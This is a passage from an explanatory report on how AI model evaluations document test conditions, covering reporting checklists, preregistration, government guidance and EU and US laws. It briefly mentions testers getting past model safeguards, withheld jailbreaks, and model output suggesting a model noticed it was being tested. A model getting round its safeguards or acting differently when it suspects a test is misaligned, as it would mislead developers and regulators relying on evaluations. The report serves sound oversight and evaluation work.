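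The baseline category covers who the human participants were and how the testers recruited them, details that would have exposed the weakness in GPT-4's bar exam percentile. If there was no human comparison, the developer has to explain why and offer another way to judge the score. The interpretation category covers the overall conclusion about risk, the results that would have changed it, any serious disagreement among the staff, and a forecast of how much elicitation might improve the model over the next three to six months.

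The placement of the inference budget is questionable, because a report can earn half a point for elicitation without stating its token limit, which can make a large difference to the model's score. However, McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

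Some details on this list, such as how testers got past a model's safeguards, aren't safe to publish. A developer may leave them out without lowering its score if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the model report. This is called third-party attestation. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, so the main new step would be the public statement. Readers would learn from it that someone competent had seen the missing details, but they still couldn't compare the set-up with another company's.

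STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself. A developer who uses a public benchmark and leaves out its human baseline gets no credit for the baseline, even if it is in the paper that introduced the benchmark. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search other documents, and developers can't rely on a source that describes a slightly different version of the test. To limit the extra work, McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and let developers describe a shared set-up once for all their tests.

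### How Evaluation Cards works

Developers write new documentation for STREAM, whereas Evaluation Cards assembles existing records from three sources. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation.

Results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public repository that the coalition launched in February 2026. Converters translate the output of common testing programs into the format, and anyone can contribute results. Each record can include the score, the settings and the tester's relationship to the developer. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a program that uses a language model to draft a structured summary of a benchmark from its papers and repositories. Facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes, come from public catalogues.

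Software then matches the names, because the system can't combine results for the same model if one source writes "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version, while "gpt-4" is a general name that has referred to more than one version. If the software treats them as the same model, it hides a difference that the cards should show.

Each score gets a five-level path in place of the usual model, benchmark and number. For the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, the path is:

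MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced mathematics → accuracy

The first level is the family, a group of related benchmarks. The second is the composite, a published collection that includes the benchmark, in this case Artificial Analysis's. Some benchmarks don't belong to a composite. The third level is the benchmark itself, the fourth is a split, which is a part of the benchmark, and the fifth is the scoring rule.

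Other figures for the same model show why the path helps. Three organisations report results for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest, like the 99.4%, comes from Artificial Analysis. The two can be consistent if one covers all 500 problems and the other only the advanced ones, which a reader couldn't tell from the word "MATH". The path doesn't explain the 14-point range between organisations, so a reader also needs the settings.

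Four automatic signals indicate how far a reader can rely on each record. The reproducibility signal lists missing settings. In the June 2026 version, it checked only the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, the scaffold, the test plan and the limits. A record could therefore have passed without stating that its score was based on 1,024 samples per question. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now asks developers for a longer list that includes the reasoning budget, the scaffold's version, the test set and the number of attempts.

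Completeness is the share of 28 fields that are filled in, including the benchmark's goals, scoring rubric, intended uses and known limitations. It measures whether an entry is present, so a vague entry can count as much as a careful one. Provenance shows whether the result is first-party or third-party, and any risks associated with the benchmark. It depends on testers honestly describing their relationship with the developer.

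The comparability signal appears when two reports of the same result differ by more than 5%, and it lists the settings that differ. The threshold is the same for every benchmark, whatever its size. On a 30-question test, two changed answers are enough to trigger the signal, even though they may be due to chance. On a 2,500-question test, scores of 80% and 77% don't trigger it, although chance would seldom produce such a gap between separate samples of that size.

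Readers can view the same record in two ways. The default summary mode is for policymakers and other readers without technical training. It explains in plain language what the benchmark measures, the main caveat and the intended use, and it replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Research mode lists the missing fields by name and shows scoring details and the size of any disagreement between reports. Reuel and colleagues based the split on interviews in which policy staff said they had little time to piece together technical details. But a reader who sees only that scores "may not be comparable" can't tell whether the tests used different temperatures or one had ten times the budget.

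### A checklist or an open record

These formats differ in how they handle missing information. Under STREAM, a report loses a point for a missing minimum requirement, and under VERSIO-AI, the omission can prevent publication. Evaluation Cards accepts a partly empty record and displays the gaps, without grades, rankings or a pass mark. The EvalEval Coalition's stated principles include "We do not impute" and "Gaps are data." Its *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, not as an error.

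Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms duplicate the work of writing a model report and leave the information in separate documents that are hard to compare. A permissive record also covers models whose developers would never have volunteered for it. Checklists also go out of date. VERSIO-AI's question about reasoning mode would have made no sense in early 2023, when the leading models had no such setting, and next year's models may have a setting that no current checklist mentions.

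A checklist helps authors by telling them exactly what to report. A developer can discover before publication that its report omits the number of runs, and an editor can send back a paper that is missing required details. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make it hard to give vague answers. Five people scored two real model reports with a draft of STREAM, and the team then reworded criteria that the scorers had interpreted differently.

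The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of 134,652 scores have at least one undisclosed set-up item. Displaying these gaps may put little pressure on developers, since a developer has little reason to be embarrassed by a warning that most of its competitors' results also carry. Readers can still tell a result that lacks one setting from a result that lacks all of them, but only if they look at the list of missing items.

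The permissive approach seems better for comparing thousands of existing results, most of which no journal or regulator will review. It is less suited to tests for dangerous capabilities, because when a developer relies on a low score to release a model with lighter safeguards, an unreported token limit weakens the argument for release. Treating that omission as a claim not made is too generous.

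### What software can fill in

Critics of all such forms object that people don't complete them. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers never widely adopted earlier kinds of documentation, and their own system has a similar problem. Its software doesn't extract whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, so that field depends on voluntary disclosure. In June 2026 it was empty for every benchmark. The system was new, but software could fill the other fields.

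The reply to the objection is that software can do most of the documenting, and some evidence supports this. Testers had reported GPT-5's results on 118 benchmarks. Average completeness was 93% for the 64 that Auto-BenchmarkCards had processed and 11% for the rest. The processed benchmarks may have been better documented to begin with, but much of the missing information was evidently public. A low completeness score therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark's creators were secretive, since the software may not have processed their paper yet.

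Extraction also produces errors, even about basic facts. For their audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had three language models read the same 150 papers and identify the main AI model each one tested. All three gave the same answer for about 79% of the papers. Some of the disagreement was probably over which of several tested models was the main one, but a card that names the wrong model is worse than one that leaves the field blank. Access is another obstacle, since the full text was available for only about a quarter of 18,574 papers.

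People also have trouble with the same documents. Dhar and colleagues tried to complete EvalCards by hand for three models, using only public information. For OLMo 2, an open model with unusually thorough documentation, they had to consult other papers and benchmark websites to learn which metrics the developer had used. The model's reported safety result was a single average over six datasets, so readers could not tell how it did on any one of them. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed the languages the model was "trained to work on", but not the languages it had been tested in.

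Dhar and colleagues often couldn't establish how the testers had prompted Gemini and Qwen3-4B. They put those scores in the "alternative prompting" column, which is meant for scores obtained with something other than a plain request. A reader of the finished card would conclude that the testers had used such a method, though the method was unknown. The coalition's rule against filling gaps by inference prevents this error.

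Readers cannot recover what a tester never wrote down, such as the prompts that failed in tuning, the pilot runs, and any changes made partway through a test. Evaluation Cards leaves such decisions out of its fields because they seldom appear in published work, and refers readers to other records, such as preregistrations.

Every Eval Ever partly avoids the problem because its converters can take the settings directly from the testing program's output. A temperature or token limit recorded during the run doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on a language model's reading of a PDF. But developers would have to share those records, and some will refuse because they want to protect a scaffold or keep test questions secret. The program records only what passes through it, so a faulty network set-up like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests could go unnoticed.

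## Preregistration of AI evaluations

A card describes a test that has already happened. If a company tries five prompts and documents only the best run, the card can be accurate in every field and still omit the other four runs. A preregistration is a time-stamped record, made before the test, of what the testers will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can later compare the plan with the published result and see what is missing. A card can at most note that such a plan exists. Reuel and colleagues, for instance, ask whether an evaluation's creators publicly registered its design before they built it.

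The choices that a preregistration plan fixes can determine an evaluation's result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could truthfully report "consistent" anchoring in three different models by selecting which versions to include.

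### What the testers fix in advance

The table shows an invented registration for Rowan, the model from the earlier hacking-test example. Rowan's developer will add security measures if the model solves at least 35% of the tasks.

| What is fixed | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Rowan solve at least 35% of the tasks? |
| Items | All 100 tasks in version 2 of the private set |
| System | Final checkpoint, filters off |
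| Elicitation | At most twelve prompts and three scaffolds, tuned on separate tasks |
| Inference budget | 100 million tokens per task |
| Attempt rule | First try only |
| Exclusions | Only tasks whose test machine fails to start twice |
| Analysis | Share solved, with a 95% interval |
| Result that would change the conclusion | 35 or more tasks solved |

Each entry removes a choice the developer could otherwise make after seeing the score. Suppose Rowan solves 36 of 100 tasks, and the developer then decides that four of those it solved were too easy to count. The score becomes 32 out of 96, or 33%, and Rowan no longer needs the security measures. There may be good reasons to drop those four tasks, but under the registered plan the developer would have to argue for it openly.

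Testers usually file the plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. After the run, they report every analysis they registered, explain each departure from the plan, and label anything they added later as exploratory. They may change a test for a good reason, such as an unforeseen fault in it, and the record lets readers judge whether the change was justified.

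### What happened in medicine and psychology

Registration began with clinical trials, where drug companies had an incentive to hide bad results. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted registration later, after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did.

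Some journals go further and offer registered reports, in which the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared a sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

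Registration alone may not explain that gap. The researchers chose the format themselves, and many of the registered reports were replications of earlier findings, some of which people already doubted. The journal's promise to publish also removes the reason to hide a failed prediction, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of fixing the plan in advance. The effect may differ in size for AI benchmarks, since a benchmark run usually produces a score rather than supporting or rejecting a hypothesis.

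### PREP-Eval, step by step

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts preregistration to AI evaluations of any kind. Its protocol has six phases, with registration at the end of the third.

1. **Goals.** The team writes down why it is running the evaluation and what would count as success, then turns this into metrics and an acceptable margin of error. It also lists its budget, its staff, its access to the system and the main risks to the project.
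2. **Design.** The team surveys the available tests, chooses among them for a better reason than popularity, and specifies the analysis.
3. **Plan.** The team drafts a timetable, circulates the plan for comment and lodges everything so far in a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive details.
4. **Data collection.** The team sets up the test, runs any pilots and then the full test, and records versions, settings and errors.
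5. **Analysis.** The team looks over the data, carries out the planned analysis, and checks its assumptions and uncertainty.
6. **Conclusions.** The team reviews what worked and files a final report beside the original plan, with an explanation of each deviation.

Pilots come after registration in this sequence, so a prompt that the team repairs during a pilot appears in the record as a change. Vaccaro's template covers the work before registration, including how many prompts researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers may have chosen a prompt after fifteen drafts because it gave the expected answer, so a careful registration needs records of both the earlier work and the later changes. The template is also more specific about settings, with fields for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the token and retry limits,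 and the version of any model used as a grader.

Carro and colleagues work through six use cases. Five are published studies, none of them registered at the time, that they rewrote in the protocol's format. The sixth is an invented example of what a registered plan would contain. In it, a country's authorities use face-recognition system A to search recordings from airports and stations, and want to know whether system B is better. The plan allows 18 weeks and $100,000. The team will run both systems at default settings, without tuning, on 1,000 hours of video and 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations of age, gender and race. Before collecting any data, the team will publish the plan and spend two weeks gathering comments from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and others.

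Those comments would be useful, because the plan has at least two flaws. One snapshot a second for 1,000 hours is 3.6 million snapshots, not the 360,000 stated. The plan also requires an error below 1% for every group, which a group with few people can't meet. If a system finds 90% of faces, the standard error is about 0.8 points with 1,500 independent faces but about 9 points with ten. Extra snapshots of the same ten people would help only a little. A reviewer could point this out in the second week, while the team still had time to recruit more people or settle for broader groups.

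### Stating what would change the conclusion

The face-recognition plan doesn't say which results would lead the authorities to replace system A, since they will decide that separately. For tests of dangerous abilities, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state in writing how results would affect their conclusions. A developer earns half a point on this criterion of STREAM by stating its falsification conditions, meaning the evidence that could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For the full point, it must also state whether it registered these conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

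In their sample text, an invented developer sends its conditions to the British and American government testing institutes before running its evaluations. It will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.
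- Testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stronger protections.

An outsider could check the first three against published numbers. The last two depend on people's judgement, and the people judging the fourth may be the developer's own staff, so registering these two constrains the developer less. Conditions must also be realistically attainable. A developer that promised to act only if its model scored 99% would satisfy the wording without taking any risk.

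Read literally, the criterion gives full credit to a developer that honestly states it registered nothing, so it rewards openness about registration more than registration itself.

### A registered study that lists its deviations

*Frontier Lag* audits how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the study on OSF, and their paper lists many departures from the plan. They had intended to extract data with GPT-5.4 mini but switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token. They had planned to use only abstracts but added the full text of 4,766 papers. They also left out one of their registered hypothesis tests and a planned check of how the results varied across many reasonable analyses, omissions that a card written after the study would have had no field to record.

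Two breaches of stopping rules are more serious. The first rule required the researchers to halt if two human coders' agreement on which model a paper had tested fell below 0.80 on a standard scale. Agreement was 0.68, but the researchers calculated it as 0.90 at the time and carried on. The second rule required the three language models described earlier to agree in their readings of the same papers at least 80% of the time. They agreed 79.2% of the time, and the researchers didn't enforce the halt. With the registered rule for choosing a paper's main model, the figure was 85.1%. The second miss looks harmless and the first less so, and readers can judge both because the limits were on record.

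The registration has weaknesses too. The paper states only that the registration came before the preprint, which doesn't establish that it came before the analysis. The full log of deviations is available only on request. Gringras and Salahshoor concede that one main prediction, that the tested models would trail the best available, could hardly have failed, so the informative result there is the size of the gap.

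A log can also grow too long to be very useful. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of model rankings, lists 147 amendments. Few readers will check them all, but when an amendment bears on a hypothesis, the paper discloses it at the relevant point in the text. The paper sorts evidence into three tiers, with registered and audited results at the top and results from a single random seed at the bottom.

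### Tuning, frequent releases and private tests

Elicitation is exploratory, so testers can't register the best prompt in advance, but they can register a limit on their search. In the Rowan plan, the developer may try any twelve prompts, provided it tunes them on separate tasks and then freezes the set-up. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, similarly fixed the final dataset, scoring rules and stopping criteria, capped the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt.

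This answers the objection well for a test with a separate final set. It is less suited to open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards, where testers follow whatever works. In a danger test, the developer also must not use the plan as a reason to ignore evidence of danger. If a thirteenth prompt lets Rowan solve 45 tasks, the developer should report that result as exploratory and still act on it, because a real attacker wouldn't stop after twelve prompts.

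Testers can reuse one plan for a series of models, changing only the entry for the system, so frequent model releases need not make the plan out of date. Carro and colleagues note that AISI said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its work, but they advise against PREP-Eval for very short timelines and for routine tests whose methods are settled. For a routine benchmark, a public protocol with numbered versions would provide much of the same benefit.

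Preregistration takes extra work. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites evidence that it can add stress and lengthen projects, though researchers generally recommend it. The paper calls for AI journals and conferences to require preregistration, which they did not do at the time. On the extra work, Carro and colleagues argue that planning early is cheaper than finding out after an expensive run that there are too few data points.

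Developers of private tests worry that a public plan would reveal their questions or help a rival. They can avoid this with a sealed registration, in which they file the plan privately or publish only its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed, since altering even one comma would produce a different string. Adding a short random text to the file before computing the hash stops outsiders from confirming a guess at its contents.

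Sealing protects the questions, but a developer could seal ten plans with ten different thresholds and later release only the one that fits the result. A registry could prevent this by showing how many plans each developer has sealed and opening them all on a fixed date. Sharing the plan with a government institute, as in McCaslin and colleagues' example, also works, because someone outside the company reads it before the test.

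### Running the test first and registering later

The time stamp on a preregistration shows when the plan was filed, but not whether anyone had already seen the results. An AI tester can run an entire experiment in an afternoon, without witnesses, and register it the next day as if it were new, whereas a psychologist who registered a finished study this way would have to conceal participants, payments and dates.

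Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers ask for changes to the plan, so that a test already run in secret no longer matches it. This would expose a tester who doesn't redo the test, but if the test is easy to repeat, a tester can rerun it with the changes and still benefit from having seen the first result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the frequent release of new models to reduce p-hacking. Researchers register their plan with a rule for which future models qualify, then run it on the first qualifying model released. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't have tuned their prompts on it.

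To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues ran 11 set-ups on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. A set-up that labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written counted as giving a false finding. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have come out lower in calories about half the time. Across 20 models, a set-up that gave a false finding on one model did not repeat it on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. When Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, six of the seven set-ups that had given false findings on the previous model did not do so on the next one, Grok 4.20.

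Some of this protection comes from chance. On the diary task, the threshold for a false finding was 53% of the 100 pairs, which a model guessing at random would reach about 31% of the time, so many such findings would disappear on any fresh run. The protocol is still useful for catching them, but about a quarter of the false findings in the two tasks carried over to the next model.

The next-model rule suits academics who use language models as research tools. It is much less useful for a developer testing its own model before release, because the developer has the model first. The developer could register the test before the final checkpoint exists, but it can usually try the test on earlier checkpoints that behave much the same. Readers therefore have to rely largely on the developer's word that it registered an in-house test before it knew the likely result.

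An outside party can help readers check that an evaluation plan was written before the results were known. One organisation could hold the test items and release them only after the developer has registered its plan. An outside evaluator could also register a plan before it receives the model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, so a plan dated before that week could not have drawn on the evaluation's results.

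## Official guidance and legal duties to report test conditions

The main laws on advanced AI models, in the European Union, California and New York, cover tests of whether a model could cause large-scale harm. A company can therefore publish a coding score without reporting the test conditions and not break any of these laws. Governments have also published advice on reporting ordinary benchmark results, but following it is voluntary.

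### NIST's draft practices

The main US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It is for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI systems. It is probably still a draft, since the international network cited it as one in July and the center's notices on the NIST website in early December didn't include a final version.

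The practices run from choosing a benchmark to publishing the results. Evaluators should record their settings when they design the test. The center considers internet access an especially important setting, because a model may look up the answers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). In the published report, evaluators should give a margin of error (the subject of NIST AI 800-3), share the evaluation's details and data, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covered.

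The advice on sharing data would probably help outsiders most. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the average. A reader could then compare two models item by item, or recalculate an old score once someone has identified the faulty items.

NIST also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers used transcripts to check whether agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, followed a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, but the final scores didn't show this. The researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. But transcripts usually include the test questions, so a tester who needs to keep those private can't publish full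 transcripts.

NIST acknowledges that a margin of error may not reflect the effect of a different prompt format or test environment. The Princeton researchers recommend measuring this effect by rewording the instructions, rearranging the data and introducing faults such as timeouts. They also want evaluators to say whether a system is meant to work alone or with a person checking it, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for an unsupervised agent.

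### The international network and Canada

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for third parties that run existing automated tests. Besides its advice on elicitation, it lists many conditions that evaluators should record. These include which company hosted the model, the number of tries and the rule for combining them, the exact version of the evaluation code, whether the safeguards were on and why, and what happened if anyone tried to get around them.

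Most of this goes into the evaluator's own records. The network explicitly asks evaluators to report only a few items with the results, mainly the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty, and any model output suggesting that the interaction might be a test. An evaluator could keep all the recommended records and still publish a score without its attempt rule.

The guidance also leaves out many tests that developers use to judge danger. It doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, tests that need expert judges, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI's help. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The network says many of the practices in the guidance also suit agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports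 that agents will get particular attention in the next round of work.

Uplift studies may get official US guidance sooner. NIST opened a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, with comments due by February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's list, published by ISED, is less technical but applies to evaluators of every kind, including developers. It asks them to disclose at least:

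- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to represent
- what they measured and how
- the model or system, with its version and settings
- the uncertainty and other limits on interpretation
- any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

The first item includes whether the test represents one try by an ordinary user or hundreds of tries by someone determined to get a forbidden answer. The second includes the version of any model used as a grader, the instructions it was given, and how far people checked its grades. ISED wants the amount of disclosure to match the system's risks, so a test of a shop's chatbot would need a shorter report than a test of whether a system helps with biological weapons.

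ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one from the US center. A shared template lets readers find the same condition in the same place in different reports. But ISED warns that too rigid a format could encourage gaming or fail to suit some kinds of test. Neither the templates nor any of the guidance sets a legal deadline or requires anyone to send a report to a regulator.

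### What the laws require

The EU's rules come from its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
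| Who must report on risk tests | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above $10^{26}$ training operations | Much the same as California |
| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
| Deadline | Release of the model, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Release of the model | Release of the model |
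| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

All three laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them. A developer that builds a dangerous model with less computing power may therefore have no duty to report its tests, although the European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as covered.

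### The EU's model reports

The AI Act has little detail on test conditions. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and document the strategy, criteria, metrics and results. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

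Under the Code, a signatory writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. For the evaluations that bear on systemic risk, the report must include all the results and describe:

- how the testers ran the evaluation and which tasks it contained
- how they scored the answers
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and across model versions and test settings
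- what access and resources the company's own testers and any outside evaluators had.

The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These let officials see some of the raw evidence, but five may be too few to reveal a fault. If a fault such as a cut-off answer affected 10% of the runs, five random samples would include a faulty run only 41% of the time ($1-0.9^5$). Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

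Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for the tests themselves. As the international network notes, it requires internal validity (the result is sound under the test's own conditions), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). The developer must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers it is worried about, and the tools and scaffolds it expects users to have. Fully disclosing a weak test would therefore not meet the standard. Developers can support a claim of reproducibility by giving the AI Office their data, code and a description of the test environment.

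The public may see little of this information. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The published version must describe the results and safety measures at a high level, but it need not include the token limit or the number of attempts.

### California's summaries

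SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Every developer it covers must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers above the revenue threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

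The law doesn't specify which test conditions a summary must include, so a summary can leave most of them out. Large developers must separately publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their danger thresholds, so a reader can at least compare the result with the developer's stated approach. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

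The invented model Rowan scored 14% with 1 million tokens per task, below its developer's threshold of 35%, but 41% with 100 million. If the developer ran only the cheaper test, it would have to describe its elicitation to the EU AI Office, whose staff could object that a serious attacker would spend more than a dollar per task. In California, the same developer could publish a summary that gave the 14% score without stating the token limit.

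SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this protects readers more against concealment than against weak tests. A developer that knew about the 41% and published only the 14% might well break the rule. One that had never tried a larger budget would have a better defence, because the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

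### New York's narrower law

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that modeled it on California's law, which has no such requirement. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but neither change requires developers to disclose how they ran a benchmark.

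There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

### What evaluators may withhold

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous content, adversarial methods and test items that could leak into training data.

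Withholding hazardous content is the easiest to justify, since publishing it would give readers the help that the test is meant to detect. The evaluator can perhaps write harmless examples in the same style to publish instead. There is a similar reason to withhold adversarial methods, since a successful jailbreak can work for anyone who copies it until the developer fixes the problem.

Even harmless private items need protection from contamination. ISED suggests keeping part of each benchmark private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, contamination is a likely explanation. The private part probably has to be large, because developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training.

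ISED recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and developers may need a full account of any vulnerability to fix it. A company needs to see the jailbreak that defeated its safeguards, but it should not hold the private questions that will be used to test its next model. ISED considers impartial third parties better suited to keep those.

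NIST runs a testing programme that will report the main facts about each test while keeping the questions secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that NIST tests volunteered models on hidden data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) says it will name the dataset, task, model and metric in the published results and give the scores with their uncertainty. The list doesn't include the prompt or the inference budget, which NIST could also publish without revealing the hidden data.

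### Can secrecy become an excuse?

A developer could cite safety to hide a weak test or an embarrassing result. Readers can check such a claim by asking what harm publishing each missing detail could do. A token limit, the number of items or the date of a model version will rarely help anyone build a weapon, and none of them can contaminate a benchmark. A safety argument for withholding the test questions therefore doesn't justify withholding these details. Elicitation details are harder to judge, because a prompt or scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking could be dangerous to publish.

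Commercial secrecy leaves more room for abuse. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, and the EU Code lets them remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary, though ISED doesn't include commercial secrecy among its reasons for withholding details. A company could plausibly describe its scaffold, or even its inference budget, as a trade secret. The claim could be honest, since competitors might learn something from these details, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was.

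California requires developers to describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could later check whether the reason was true, but nobody has to check it before the model's release. The EU's approach is stronger here because the AI Office receives the model report without commercial redactions, but the public has to trust officials to notice what is wrong.

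That trust depends on the institution. The US center that wrote NIST AI 800-2 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It leads evaluations of national-security risks under voluntary agreements with companies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026 says the center has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more influence and money.

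The AP also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems were no longer public. The center's notices do, however, include an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14. The AP's account doesn't show that the center is hiding bad results. But when a trusted body publishes nothing about a test, the public can't tell whether it found a hazard, found none, or never finished the test.

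Giving outsiders access to a company is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Someone also has to tell the public what the outsiders examined and whether they agree with the developer. Third-party attestation under STREAM does part of this.

A useful notice states what was withheld, why, and who has seen it. Rowan's developer might write: "We withheld the 100 tasks to keep them out of training data. A government institute has reviewed them and our grading. The token limit, number of attempts and margin of error are in this report." If a developer writes only "we have omitted details for safety reasons", readers can't judge whether safety was the reason.

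## How much developers and researchers disclose

Most guidance on reporting test conditions is voluntary, and the laws leave much of the detail to developers. Four audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how much developers and researchers disclose. One covered public benchmark scores of all kinds, one covered safety tests in company reports, and two covered academic papers.

### Public benchmark scores

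In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues ran Evaluation Cards on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the results for agents included the test plan or the limits on the run.

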